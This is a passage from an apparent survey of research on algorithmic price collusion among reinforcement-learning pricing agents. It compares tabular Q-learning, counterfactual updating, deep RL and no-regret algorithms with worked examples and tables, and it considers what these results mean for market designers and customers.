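| 2 | 15 | 0 | 1 | 15 | 17,000 |
| 2 | 15 | 1 | 225 | 3,375 | 21.5 |
| 2 | 15 | 2 | 50,625 | 759,375 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 15 | 1 | 3,375 | 50,625 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 15 | 1 | 50,625 | 759,375 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 50 | 1 | 2,500 | 125,000 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 100 | 1 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 200 | 1 | 40,000 | 8,000,000 | 0.01 |

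A second period of memory lets an agent use more elaborate punishments, but at this rate of exploration the agent would try most entries in its table only when it already rated them best. The extra memory may also add little. Calvano and colleagues suggest that a rich set of prices can substitute for a long memory, as such a set did in the hand-written grim-trigger rule.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso enlarged the table without changing what the agents could observe. They trained 1,024 pairs at each grid size, keeping the price range and the training budget of 2 million periods fixed. The average price index fell from 0.64 with 15 prices to 0.33 with 50, 0.24 with 100 and 0.23 with 200. They attribute the fall to exploration spread over too many situations. This is a better explanation than difficulty with punishment, because each agent on a fine grid still sees both prices and can respond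 with any price on the grid.

The agents with the finest price grids may have learned almost nothing. The standard deviation across pairs fell from 0.13 with 15 prices to below 0.003 with 100 or 200, so nearly every pair ended at the same price. An index of 0.23 or 0.24 corresponds to a price of about 1.58. This is the best reply to random pricing, and it has the highest initial value in every row of the benchmark's table. If these agents started from the same values, they were probably still following them at the end of training, and their prices would be above the competitive level without any coordination.

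A fine price grid may only postpone coordination, so a designer should not count on it to protect customers. When Calvano and colleagues trained agents with 100 prices until their policies were stable, the profit gain was 0.70. Two sellers charging the same price need an index of about 0.5 to earn that much, which is twice the index that the fixed budget produced.

Some changes to a market make learning less thorough and also weaken punishment. When one seller entered and left at random, both agents played best responses in fewer than 10 percent of sessions, and punishments were so mild that undercutting was often profitable. Calvano and colleagues attribute this to both the larger table the agents had to learn and the added uncertainty, but their experiment does not separate the two effects.

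### Hiding the rival's price

A designer can both shrink the table and block retaliation by showing each agent only its own last price. Eschenbaum and colleagues tried this in their market with 20 prices, where it cuts the table from 8,000 entries to 400. Profits stayed high in some settings, mainly those where the sellers had higher costs. When they rematched these agents with learning off, profits were virtually the same as in training.

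Eschenbaum and colleagues point to simpler patterns, but there is also a more mechanical reason. Once learning and exploration stop, such an agent's next price depends only on its own last price, so it follows the same sequence of prices even with a new partner.

This also means a frozen agent cannot punish its rival, which could undercut it forever without provoking a reaction. An agent may still punish itself, as Courthoud found, but the threat of a rival's response does not keep these prices high.

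Hiding rivals' prices from agents can remove retaliation and still leave customers worse off than if the agents could see them. An agent trained on both prices coordinates much less when it faces a new rival, while one trained only on its own price keeps its prices high. When these rematched own-price agents continued learning, their profits fell, which is consistent with their arrangement being open to undercutting. Eschenbaum and colleagues warn that competing firms could exploit this by agreeing on how to design their algorithms, without coordinating prices.

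### Observing rivals through noise

Under imperfect monitoring, an agent sees only a noisy signal of its rival's action. A seller that observes the market price but not its rival's output cannot tell whether a low price came from overproduction or weak demand. If it punishes every low price, it starts price wars even when weak demand was the cause, but a rival can overproduce a little without risk if the seller punishes only extremely low prices.

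When Calvano and colleagues added random demand to their 2020 benchmark, both sellers still saw each other's prices, so this problem did not arise. The drop in profit gain that followed more likely reflects noisier learning. In 2021 they studied a quantity-setting market with random demand, where *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* reports similar collusive behaviour.

Outside product pricing, *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates two Q-learning traders who know what an asset is worth before others do. The more they trade on that knowledge, the closer the market price moves to the true value and the less they earn on each unit. Together they earn the most if both hold back, but each gains by trading more aggressively while the other holds back.

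The outsiders are the other investors. Some, called noise traders, place orders unrelated to the asset's value. Others buy when the price is below its usual level and sell when it is above, regardless of the latest news. This second group represents retail investors who follow price patterns and institutions such as pension funds. A market maker sets the price after seeing the total orders from informed traders and noise traders.

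Each informed trader remembers the last price and the last true value but never sees the other's order. By comparing the two, it can tell whether the price moved further toward the value than restrained trading would explain. If it did, the other trader may have been aggressive, or noise traders may have pushed the price the same way. A price-trigger strategy sets a threshold for that movement and switches temporarily to competitive trading when the price crosses it.

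Dou and colleagues proved that price-trigger strategies can support an equilibrium only if noise trading is small and enough investors ignore the news. Under these conditions, their Q-learners did learn such strategies. Letting the agents also observe past orders or longer histories strengthened their coordination and raised profits. Training continued until policies were stable, which took between 20 million and 50 billion periods, so larger tables did not leave the agents with too little experience, as they would under a fixed training budget.

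When noise was high, the agents did not learn to punish, but they still earned more than competitive traders. Dou and colleagues trace this to a bias in learning. Take an invented example with a learning rate of 0.1 and no concern for the future. A cautious order always earns 9, while an aggressive order earns 10 on average but varies widely. An agent that rates the aggressive order correctly at 10 and then loses 10 lowers the rating to

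0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−10) = 8

The agent now prefers the cautious order and rarely tries the aggressive one again, so the error persists. If it had earned 30 instead, the rating would have risen to 12, but the agent would have kept placing aggressive orders and later results would have corrected the rating. Therefore, only bad luck has a lasting effect on the rating. This affects aggressive orders most because their payoffs vary most, so both traders end up cautious without any threat.

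Under price-trigger strategies, the traders profit mainly at the expense of investors who ignore the news, whereas under the learning bias they profit mainly at the expense of noise traders. In both cases, prices carry less information about the asset's value.

Less noise strengthens coordination that depends on punishment, because rivals become easier to monitor, but it weakens coordination that comes from bias, because payoffs become easier to learn. To help tell the two apart, a designer can rerun training with slightly less noise and check whether profits rise or fall. The change should be small, because a large cut in noise could both remove the bias and make punishment possible. The discount factor also helps to distinguish them, because greater patience strengthens coordination that depends on punishment and has little effect on coordination that comes from bias.

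## Choosing how values are updated

Ordinary Q-learning revises one rating per period, the one for the price the agent just charged. A counterfactual update revises every rating in the row, using what each price would have earned against the price the rival actually charged:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [π(a, p) + δ · max Q(s_a, a′)], for every price a

Here p is the rival's price, and s_a is the situation that would have followed from charging a. An agent that updates this way can discover that undercutting is profitable even if it has never tried it.

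Economists call counterfactual updating synchronous and ordinary updating asynchronous. The terms are easy to misread because *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* uses "asynchronous" for sellers that change their prices at different times.

### Two sellers at the same high price

For example, two sellers offer the same product at a unit cost of 2. Each period, customers buy one unit from the cheaper seller, or half a unit from each if prices are equal. The sellers have no memory, no concern for the future and a learning rate of 0.1. Both have settled on a price of 8.00, which earns each 3.00. Either could earn 5.90 by charging 7.90, but both rate that price at only 2.50, because each last tried it when the other was often cheaper.

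With ordinary updating, nothing changes. Each period confirms the rating of 8.00, and the rating of 7.90 stays at 2.50 for as long as neither seller experiments. With counterfactual updating, each seller sees that the other charged 8.00 and revises the rating of 7.90 to

0.9 × 2.50 + 0.1 × 5.90 = 2.84

If the next two prices down also start at 2.50, the counterfactual learners' ratings develop like this:

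| Round | Both charge | 8.00 | 7.90 | 7.80 | 7.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 3.00 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| 1 | 8.00 | 3.00 | 2.84 | 2.83 | 2.82 |
| 2 | 8.00 | 3.00 | 3.15 | 3.13 | 3.11 |
| 3 | 7.90 | 2.70 | 3.13 | 3.39 | 3.37 |
| 4 | 7.80 | 2.43 | 2.81 | 3.34 | 3.60 |

In round 5 both agents charge 7.70. An ordinary learner would have to try 7.90 at least twice, with its rival still at 8.00 both times, before it rated undercutting above keeping its price unchanged.

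### Competitive prices in about a hundred rounds

Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2023), in *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing*, compared the two kinds of update in this market. Customers pay up to 10, so the monopoly price is 10. Sellers choose from 100 prices between 0.01 and 10, and on that grid 2.03 and 2.13 are both competitive prices. The agents had no memory, put no weight on the future and always charged their highest-rated price. They explored only because their initial values were optimistic. These values were random numbers between 10 and 20, while the most a seller can earn in a period is 8.

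In 1,000 runs, the counterfactual learners always ended at a price of 2.03 or 2.13, and their prices stopped changing after 115 rounds. The ordinary learners' prices took 4,550 rounds to stop changing and ended at a median of 8.39. Their lowest final price was 4.65, so no run came close to competitive prices. Customers value the product at 10, so their surplus was 1.61 at the median price, compared with 7.87 at a price of 2.13.

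Counterfactual learners are fast because they update the rating of every price in every round, which reduces the influence of all the initial values at once. After 50 rounds, a price's initial value makes up only half a percent of its rating. An ordinary learner updates only the price it charges, so it must charge each of its 100 prices 50 times to reach the same point.

Chica and colleagues worked out when ordinary learners lock into a shared price. Without memory or discounting, both sellers must rate that price highest, and it must earn each of them more than their rating of any other price. These conditions also suggest why the final prices are so high. A shared price of 9 earns each seller 3.50, while a shared price of 3 earns 0.50, so as the optimistic ratings fall, high shared prices are the first to earn more than the ratings of the alternatives. In one run that Asker and colleagues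 traced, the sellers matched each other's price 22 times before the shared price earned more than every other rating, and they then stayed at 8.89.

The gap appears in other markets too. With logit demand, the median price was 2.53 for counterfactual learners and 8.59 for ordinary ones. When sellers chose quantities, the market price was 4.67 for counterfactual learners, which is the competitive level, and 5.84 for ordinary ones. The monopoly price in that market was 6.

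Ordinary learners are less likely to lock into prices above the competitive level when there are more sellers. With identical products, the share of runs that ended above the competitive price fell from 100 percent with two sellers to 72 percent with three, 20 percent with four and 0.1 percent with ten. With logit demand, the share was still 61 percent with six sellers, but prices in most of these larger markets were only slightly above the competitive level. With five sellers, for example, the median price was 2.43, compared with a competitive price of 2.33.

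### What the proofs cover

For two sellers that care only about current profit, Asker and colleagues also proved that if counterfactual learners ever charge a pair of prices that is an equilibrium of the one-round game, they keep charging it. If their prices settle at all, they settle at such an equilibrium. Ordinary learners, by contrast, can settle at any price on the grid.

While two sellers that are counterfactual learners keep their prices fixed, each seller's rating of every price moves toward what that price would earn against the rival's current price. If another price would earn more, its rating eventually overtakes that of the current price, and the seller switches. This holds for any profit function, any initial ratings and any learning rate between 0 and 1, even when sellers remember past prices.

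The result for ordinary learners needs a condition on the initial values. For any given price, there must be some chance that a seller initially values it above all other prices but below the least that price could earn against any rival price. In this market, a price above cost earns nothing if the rival undercuts it, so the initial values would have to be negative. The simulated agents' initial values were between 10 and 20, so the proof does not apply to them. The earlier version of the paper, Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022), also titled *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing*, instead requires some chance that initial values are at or above the highest possible profit. That condition fits the simulations but is not the one the proof needs, so the simulations are better evidence here than the theorem.

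For counterfactual learners, the proposition also does not show that prices ever settle. In *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion*, Xu and Zhao prove that they do in two-seller games where the cheaper seller takes the whole market and there is only one equilibrium. In these games, counterfactual learners without memory reach the equilibrium from any initial ratings and at any discount factor, without experimenting.

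The discount factor drops out because, without memory, the term δ · max Q is the same for every price. The difference between two ratings therefore changes by

Q(a) − Q(b) ← (1 − α) · [Q(a) − Q(b)] + α · [π(a, p) − π(b, p)]

An agent's choice of price depends only on these differences. A patient agent's ratings may be far too high, but once the initial differences have faded, they are too high by the same amount for every price. Inflated estimates therefore cannot keep a counterfactual learner at high prices the way they kept Xu and Zhao's patient ordinary learners there.

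### Random experiments and a rule about demand

Counterfactual updating requires a lot of information, so Asker and colleagues tested two less demanding remedies for ordinary learners. The first added random experimentation to the optimistic initial values. In round k, each agent picked a random price with probability k^(−1/θ), so exploration faded more slowly when θ was larger. After 10,000 rounds, about twice as long as ordinary learners need to settle, the agents stopped experimenting and continued until prices stopped changing. The second column below is calculated from the formula.

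| θ | Random trials per price | Exploration rate when experiments stop | Median final price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.01% | 8.03 |
| 4 | 13 | 10% | 6.27 |
| 7 | 31 | 27% | 4.65 |
| 10 | 44 | 40% | 4.15 |

Even with the most intensive experimentation, the median price was about twice the competitive price. This experimentation also doubled the computing time, and in a live market each random price could cost the seller money. Asker and colleagues are therefore sceptical that simple experimentation is a practical solution.

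Their test may be too harsh because the experiments end abruptly. Suppose a rival prices at random 40 percent of the time and otherwise charges the competitive price. A seller charging 6 then wins the market in 16 percent of periods and earns 0.64 on average, whereas a price of 2.13 earns at most 0.13. The agents were therefore right to assign high values to high prices until the experiments stopped. After that, any shared price above about 3.30 earns each seller more than 0.64, so the pair can keep charging it. The memoryless agents of Calvano and colleagues, which started from neutral values and gradually explored less, reached the competitive price. The results in the table are therefore good evidence against a burst of experiments that ends abruptly, but weaker evidence against random exploration in general.

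The other remedy was to build in one piece of economics, that a seller cannot sell more by raising its price or less by lowering it. Suppose a seller with unit cost c charges p* and sells d units. It can then reason about every other price p above cost:

- If p is higher than p*, the seller would have sold at most d units and earned at most (p − c) · d. If its rating of p is above that, it moves the rating down toward it.
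- If p is lower than p*, the seller would have sold at least d units and earned at least (p − c) · d. If its rating of p is below that, it moves the rating up toward it.

The agent needs data on its own cost and sales, but not its rival's price or the demand function. If it charges 5 and sells nothing, it would also have sold nothing at any higher price, so it lowers about 50 ratings at once. An ordinary learner would have to try those prices one by one.

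With this rule, all 100 runs ended at prices between 2.03 and 3.84, and they got there at least ten times as fast as with ordinary updating. Under logit demand, the median price fell from 8.59 to 2.89, close to the 2.53 produced with exact counterfactuals, but at least one run still ended at 9.60.

The rule lowers prices by removing inflated ratings from high prices early in training, before the sellers can lock into one of them. It does not reveal that undercutting pays. When two sellers share the market at 8.00, each sells half a unit, so the rule implies that 7.90 would earn at least 5.90 × 0.5 = 2.95, which is less than the 3.00 they already earn. The same is true of any undercut from any shared price, because a smaller margin on the same sales always earns less. A pair that has already locked into a high price will therefore stay there, so a designer should apply the rule from the first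 round.

### When future profits count

Asker and colleagues then gave the agents one period of memory and a discount factor of 0.95, which they write as β. They again used optimistic initial values and reduced the grid to 25 prices, on which the highest competitive price is 2.51. The experiments in the second row used θ = 4 and lasted 10 million rounds.

| Median final price, δ = 0.95 | Ordinary | Counterfactual |
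|---|---|---|
| Two sellers | 10.00 | 6.25 |
| Two sellers, with random experiments | 9.58 | 4.59 |
| Three sellers | 9.17 | 3.34 |

Counterfactual updating still helped customers a great deal, but it no longer brought prices down to the competitive level. With two sellers, the median price was halfway between the competitive and monopoly levels. The demand rule also became much less effective, with a median price of 7.50, though it lowered prices more than adding a third ordinary learner did. Learning was far slower than before, with prices settling after about 750,000 rounds under counterfactual updating and 4 million under ordinary updating.

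The update gets the current profit from undercutting right, but it can be wrong about what happens next. That part of the estimate comes from the row for the situation after an undercut, and the agents stop visiting that row once they have settled. In this market, two sellers who share a price of 6.25 earn 2.13 each per period, which is worth 42.5 at a discount factor of 0.95. Undercutting by one step earns 3.84 at once. A seller will still refuse to undercut if it values the following situation at less than

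(42.5 − 3.84) / 0.95 = 40.7

An estimate just 4 percent below the value of carrying on is therefore enough to deter it. That estimate may be accurate because the rival would retaliate, or it may be left over from a price war early in training.

According to Asker and colleagues, ordinary learners need correct beliefs only about the prices they charge, while counterfactual learners also need correct beliefs about the alternatives, but only those that lead to situations they keep visiting. Both kinds of learner can settle on a high price that a threat of permanently low prices appears to protect.

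To find out how much punishment contributes, Asker and colleagues compared three groups of ordinary learners on the coarser grid:

| Memory | δ | Median price |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 8.34 |
| One period | 0 | 8.75 |
| One period | 0.95 | 10.00 |

Agents in the middle row can see past prices but have no incentive to avoid retaliation. Their median price is still 6.24 above the competitive level, compared with 7.49 for the patient agents. Asker and colleagues conclude that much of the price increase has nothing to do with punishment. On these medians, the threat of retaliation could account for about a sixth of the increase, and part of that sixth may come from other ways a higher δ distorts learning.

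This comparison applies only to ordinary learners. Counterfactual learners price competitively when δ is 0, so any excess over the competitive price depends on the weight they put on the future. Asker and colleagues show that punishment could produce this excess but do not test whether it does. The forced price cuts they report involve two pairs of ordinary learners, and the rival's price fluctuated for 20 to 30 periods before settling. To find out whether counterfactual learners punish, a designer would have to calculate their best-response gains.

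### How much the agents need to be told

An ordinary learner needs only its own price and profit. An agent that calculates exact counterfactuals must also know its rival's price, its own costs and how demand depends on both prices. Calvano and colleagues object that such agents are no longer learning without supervision, and that their behaviour depends on what the designer tells them about the market. In their view, the agents in Asker and colleagues' simulations are told to expect competitive behaviour from rivals. Because that would make coordination harder to learn, Calvano and colleagues find it more notable that patient agents still charge high prices.

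The general objection is right, but the specific complaint does not apply to the update formula. The formula takes the price the rival has just charged as given, and when both sellers post prices simultaneously, a different choice by the agent could not have changed that price. Any later reaction by the rival enters through the agent's own ratings, which it learns from experience. Asker and colleagues state that their agents use no information about a rival's profits or alternatives.

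They also argue that the ordinary learner is less realistic. Even a simple shopkeeper who sees how much sells at one price draws conclusions about other prices, and a firm that pays for pricing software is unlikely to want it to ignore such information. They expect real systems to lie somewhere between the two extremes, depending on the firm's data, how often new data arrive and how much the firm invests in design. The demand rule supports their case because it has a large effect while using little information. Which simulations are closer to real markets remains unsettled, because neither side offers evidence on how deployed pricing systems update their estimates.

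Sellers may have reason to keep ordinary updating, the less informed design. When one counterfactual learner faced one ordinary learner in the market for identical products, both ended at a price of 2.13. If only one seller switches to counterfactual updating, both therefore lose the high price. Asker and colleagues calculate that ordinary updating is never worse for a seller, whatever its rival uses. A designer who works for customers, a platform or a regulator cannot rely on sellers to choose the better-informed algorithm.

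### When exact counterfactuals are unavailable

An approximate demand model may be enough to make undercutting look profitable. In the example with both sellers at 8.00, charging 7.90 looks better if the agent expects to sell more than 0.51 units, and it would actually sell one. The benchmark market leaves less room for error. A seller there serves 36 percent of customers when both charge the monopoly price, and cutting its price to 1.66 would raise its share to 62 percent. The cut looks profitable if the model predicts a share of at least 51 percent, so the model must capture a little over half of the true increase.

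Asker and colleagues suggest several ways to build such estimates: fitting demand to past prices and sales, using one or more demand models known to be imperfect, or applying what the agent learns about one price to nearby prices. Neural networks generalize across prices in this way to some extent by design. A designer with a simulator could also add artificial experience in which undercutting goes unpunished.

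The best data come from the seller's own price tests. In the 2022 version of their paper, Asker and colleagues recommend running these tests on groups of customers small enough that rivals have no reason to react. If two sellers ran tests at the same time, the results would hide the gain from undercutting, as simultaneous experiments do in training. A designer should therefore randomise the timing of tests independently of anything the rival can observe.

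Sometimes the operator of a market can supply the missing information. In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. A bidder that learns the lowest bid that would have won can calculate what every other bid would have earned, without modeling its rivals. Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, found that giving Q-learning bidders this information made bidding more competitive. Google introduced the same kind of feedback when it switched its advertising auctions to first-price. Banchio and Mantegazza proved more generally that coupling disappears when agents revise all their ratings at the same speed, and that a market designer can make this happen by providing enough feedback.

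Giving agents more information does not always help the outsider, however. In *Artificial Intelligence & Data Obfuscation*, Decarolis, Rovigatti and colleagues simulated search advertising auctions among bidders who differed from one another. The auctioneer, who is the outsider, earned substantially more when bidders had less detailed information about rival bids. According to *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion*, the likely reason for the conflict is that this auction has several equilibria. Counterfactual updating steers agents toward an equilibrium, but no theorem establishes which one they will reach, and some are worse for the auctioneer than others. Before giving agents more feedback, a designer should therefore check whether the game has a single equilibrium and whether that equilibrium is acceptable to outsiders.

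If the operator publishes rivals' prices, agents with memory can also use them to retaliate. The designer can avoid this by using a rival's price to calculate the update but leaving it out of the situation that determines which row of its value table the agent uses. The agent then learns what undercutting would have earned but cannot make its next price depend directly on the rival's last price. In the games that Xu and Zhao's theorem covers, memoryless agents that update this way end at the competitive price however patient they are, so a designer can keep a high discount factor for the parts of the task that need foresight.

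## Tabular learners, neural networks and online optimisers compared

Most of the results so far come from tabular agents, whose tables become unmanageable when a seller has many products, prices or market conditions. Designers can replace the table with a neural network, or use an algorithm that ignores the seller's situation and tracks only how well each price has done. Both alternatives have produced competitive prices in some simulations and high prices in others, often for reasons that have little to do with which algorithm was used.

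### What changes when a network replaces the table

A deep Q-network (DQN) takes last period's prices as input and outputs a rating for each price the agent could charge. It updates toward the same kind of target as tabular Q-learning, but each update adjusts the weights of the whole network instead of one table entry, so an experience with a price of 1.66 also shifts the ratings of 1.62 and 1.70. A DQN agent explores the same way a tabular one does, but it stores past periods in a replay buffer and learns from random samples of them, so it uses each experience many times.

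Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the agent's behaviour directly. Its network outputs a probability for each price, and the agent explores by drawing from those probabilities. After a batch of periods, PPO raises the probability of prices that did better than expected and lowers the rest, but limits how far one batch can move them. With a common limit of 20 percent, raising the probability of a successful price from 10 percent to more than 12 percent brings no further gain in PPO's training objective. PPO then discards the batch, because the data came from a policy the agent no longer follows.

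Soft actor-critic uses one network to rate prices and another to output the centre and spread of a bell curve. The agent draws its price from this curve, so it can charge any price in a range. It also receives a bonus for randomness, and the algorithm adjusts the size of that bonus to keep average randomness near a target. Because the target is an average, the agent can experiment more in unfamiliar situations than in familiar ones. Like DQN, the agent learns from a replay buffer.

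### Three algorithms in three markets

Frick credits Hettich's *Algorithmic Collusion: Insights from Deep Learning* (2021) with the first evidence that a neural network could speed up learning in the benchmark market. Hettich's DQN agents settled faster than tabular ones, but Frick considers them still too slow for coordination to be commercially plausible. The speedup supported a common worry that better algorithms would collude sooner.

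Deng, Schiffer and Bichler (2025), in *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found the opposite pattern. They paired each algorithm with a copy of itself in three markets, with 20 runs per market and 15 possible prices. Tabular agents trained for a million periods and the others for 100,000. The results are averages over the last 10,000 periods. The first market was the benchmark. In the second, the cheaper seller served all 1 − p customers at no cost, so the competitive price was 0 and the monopoly price was 0.50. The third was the same as the second but capped each seller's supply at 0.6 units.

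The last column below is calculated from the market rules. It gives the profit gain at the highest shared price that is a one-round equilibrium when sellers can choose from only 15 evenly spaced prices.

| Profit gain (approximate) | Tabular | DQN | PPO | Highest competitive price on the grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.12 |
| Cheapest seller takes all | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.27 |
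| The same, with limited supply | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

The price grid accounts for nearly all of the deep learners' gains. In the second market, for instance, two sellers who both charge 0.07 have a gain of 0.27, and neither can profitably undercut the other because the next price down is zero. The tabular agents clearly exceed the competitive level in the first two markets, but in the third their profits are no higher than competition on that grid allows. Deng and colleagues describe the tabular agents' prices in the third market as close to the monopoly price, but the gain would be 1 if customers always bought at 0.50, so the lower of the two prices must often have been different from 0.50.

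The tabular agents' gain of 0.6 in the benchmark market is well below the 0.85 that Calvano and colleagues found. Training may have ended too early, since the pairs in Calvano's study needed more than 1.5 million periods on average to settle. Deng and colleagues call tabular learning unstable, but their results support this mainly in the benchmark market, where tabular prices were scattered and the two sellers often charged different amounts. In the other two markets, the deep learners' prices were more scattered than the tabular agents' prices.

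Tabular agents with a higher learning rate earned more. When Deng and colleagues paired agents with rates of 0.01, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5, the faster learner usually charged less and took profit from the slower one, most clearly when the rates were far apart. A slow learner is slow to register that it is losing customers. If an agent counts only current profit, its rating of a price moves halfway to a new payoff after one update at a rate of 0.5, but takes 69 updates at 0.01.

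Deng and colleagues also varied what the tabular agents could observe. Agents that saw only their own last price ended near the competitive level, whereas Eschenbaum and colleagues found that such agents kept high profits in some settings. Prices fell when agents remembered more periods of both sellers' prices. This was probably due to too little training, because with three periods of memory the table has 171 million entries, and a million periods of training can reach fewer than 1 percent of them. DQN and PPO agents were much less sensitive to these changes.

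Deng and colleagues attribute the gap between the algorithms to the order in which agents learn from their experience. A tabular agent updates after each period in sequence, so a run of profitable high prices reinforces itself, whereas random sampling from a replay buffer breaks up such runs. They did not test this explanation by removing the buffer. A replay buffer also does not always prevent collusion, because Frick's soft actor-critic agents have one and some still learned to punish undercutting.

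### Soft actor-critic agents

Frick trained 100 pairs of soft actor-critic agents in the benchmark market for 50,000 periods. The profit gain averaged about 30 percent and ranged from 10 to 60 percent. Two sellers have a gain of 30 percent when both charge 1.56, and at that price their customers lose about a fifth as much as they would under a full monopoly.

That profit gain alone is poor evidence that the agents had learned to coordinate, because the average trained pair earned less than two sellers pricing at random would. Frick puts the gain from uniform random pricing at 40 percent, and the benchmark's demand formula gives about 52 percent for two sellers who draw prices uniformly from the range he allowed. The trained pair's average prices were still above the competitive level.

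The forced price cuts are more informative. At 50,000 periods, 36 percent of them were unprofitable, but the share was 41 percent at 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to competitive, and 29 percent at 30,000. A cut from the competitive price is unprofitable even if the rival never reacts, so a large share of cuts can be unprofitable without any punishment. The rise from 29 to 36 percent is within the margin of error.

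Frick notes that the profitable price cuts typically gained only hundredths of a percent over 100 periods. Low prices would explain most of this. At a shared price of 1.56, the best one-period undercut raises that period's profit by about 1 percent, or 0.01 percent when spread over 100 periods, even if nobody retaliates.

The price paths are better evidence that some pairs learned to punish. In the cases where a cut was unprofitable, the rival lowered its price in the next period, and both agents then gradually raised their prices again. Repeating the cut for five periods was still unprofitable in 83 percent of these cases. In one pair that Frick mapped in detail, the agents returned to their high price after small cuts but settled at a second stable point near the competitive price after a large one. With three sellers, the average gain was about 25 percent. Frick did not have to change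 how the agents explored, whereas Calvano and colleagues did so to restore high profits among three tabular sellers.

### Why results for PPO disagree

In a footnote, Frick reports that PPO agents exceed a profit gain of 80 percent within about 5,000 periods. The agents charge high prices whatever happened in the previous period, so the prices don't depend on a threat of punishment. Deng and colleagues found a gain near zero for PPO with the same demand and costs. The experiments in *By Fair Means or Foul* (Schlechtinger, Kosack and colleagues, 2024) also ended in high prices.

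| | Deng and colleagues | Frick | Schlechtinger and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sellers | 2 | 2 | 3 or 5 |
| Choice of price | 15 fixed prices | Any price in a range | 7 steps up or down from the last price |
| Periods of training | 100,000 | About 5,000 to reach the reported gain | 3.65 million |
| PPO's profit gain | Near 0 in the benchmark | Above 0.8 | Above 0.7, in some settings above 1 |

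The length of training could explain the first two results. A gain of 80 percent corresponds to a shared price of about 1.74. At that price, a seller whose rival does not react can raise its profit by about 1 percent by charging 0.01 less. PPO agents that keep experimenting should eventually discover this and start lowering their prices. Deng and colleagues averaged profits only after 90,000 periods, when an early spell of high prices could already have ended. This is a conjecture, because the two studies also gave their agents different sets of prices and Frick does not list the PPO settings. Running Frick's PPO agents for 100,000 periods would test it.

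In the third study, Schlechtinger and colleagues trained PPO and DQN agents in a market with a unit cost of 1, a competitive price of 1.01 and a monopoly price of 1.50. They varied how strongly customers favoured the cheapest seller. Prices ended above the competitive level in every run, and PPO agents earned more than DQN agents. Profit gains could exceed 1, the value when all sellers charge 1.50, because sellers could earn more by charging different prices when customers were less sensitive to price.

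Their agents chose a step a from −2, −0.14, −0.01, 0, 0.01, 0.14 and 2, and the next price followed from the last one by the rule

new price = ln(1 + e^(last price + a))

The rule keeps prices above zero but pushes them up. An agent at 1.01 that chooses a step of 0 moves to 1.32. Even the second-largest cut, −0.14, raises its price to 1.22, while the largest lowers it to 0.32, far below cost. So under the rule as printed, no agent can stay at the competitive price, and one that avoids the largest cut drifts above 2, where customers stop buying. The researchers observed prices that started near the competitive level, climbed gradually and then dropped. They interpreted this sawtooth as a sign of collaboration, but the pricing rule would produce much of it even if the agents weren't collaborating.

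Schlechtinger and colleagues report that agents with 21, 51 or 71 steps also reached high prices, so the small set of steps may not be the only cause. Retaliation is unlikely to be the main cause, because prices were about as high when each agent could see only its own last price and so could not respond to a rival's undercut. The researchers looked for coordination in the price patterns but did not force price cuts to test for it.

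Across these studies, an algorithm's name does not reliably predict whether customers will pay more. Before attributing high prices to PPO or DQN, a designer should check whether an agent can keep its price at the competitive level, how much random pricing would earn, and whether prices are still changing when training stops.

### Algorithms that minimise regret

Online optimisers choose a price each round and learn from the results, usually without keeping track of situations. Researchers judge them by regret, which compares what an algorithm earned with what the best single price would have earned against the same rival prices:

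regret after T rounds = max over p of Σ [π(p, rₜ) − π(pₜ, rₜ)]

Here pₜ is the price the algorithm charged in round t and rₜ is its rival's. An algorithm has no regret if its regret per round shrinks toward zero or below. Two benchmark sellers who always charge the monopoly price each have a regret of 0.075 per round, because undercutting to 1.66 would have earned 0.412 instead of 0.337. A no-regret algorithm therefore cannot stay at a shared monopoly price forever. The regret calculation holds the rival's prices fixed, so it leaves out any retaliation.

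But it can still help keep prices high if those prices vary. Suppose one customer per round buys from the cheaper of two sellers, paying up to 1, and the sellers have no costs. The sellers always charge the same price as each other: 1 in a quarter of rounds, 0.50 in another quarter and 0.25 in the remaining half. They split the sales and each earn 0.25 per round on average. A seller that always charged slightly less than 1 would win only a quarter of the rounds and earn just under 0.25. Always charging slightly less than 0.50 or 0.25 would also earn just under 0.25. Neither seller has any regret, yet the customer pays 0.50 on average in a market where competition would drive the price to almost zero.

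A stricter property, being mean-based, rules this out when both sellers' algorithms have it. A mean-based algorithm almost never picks a price that would have earned clearly less, on average over all past rounds, than some other price. Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2026) proved in *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* that if all sellers use mean-based algorithms, they end up at the competitive price or one next to it on the grid. The proof covers identical sellers under three common demand models, including the benchmark's, and allows for noisy profits and sellers who start at different times.

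In the benchmark market, for example, prices go up to 1.97, and the best reply to a rival charging 1.97 is about 1.68. Any price above 1.68 earns less than 1.68 does, whatever the rival charges, so both algorithms eventually drop those prices. Once neither seller goes above 1.68, the same reasoning rules out prices above 1.56, then 1.51, then 1.49, continuing toward 1.473. Each step relies only on average profits, so the sellers don't need to know each other's costs or the demand formula.

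The property requires good estimates of what unchosen prices would have earned. Exp3, a standard algorithm in this family, gets them by giving more weight to the results of prices it rarely charges. With profits scaled between 0 and 1, its estimate for a price is 1 in any round when it charges something else. When it charges the price and earns u, the estimate is 1 minus (1 − u) divided by the probability of that choice. A price that earns 0.4 and is chosen 5 percent of the time gets an estimate of −11 in those rounds and 1 in the others, which averages to 0.4. Upper-confidence-bound algorithms make no such correction, so when two copies compete, their price choices can become synchronised.

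Bichler and colleagues tested several algorithms in five two-seller markets with 21 prices. When an algorithm faced a copy of itself, three ended close to the competitive price:

- Exp3 with a constant exploration rate
- Thompson sampling, which draws a plausible average profit for each price from its current beliefs and picks the price with the highest draw
- a simple learner that usually charges the price with the best average and explores at a constant rate

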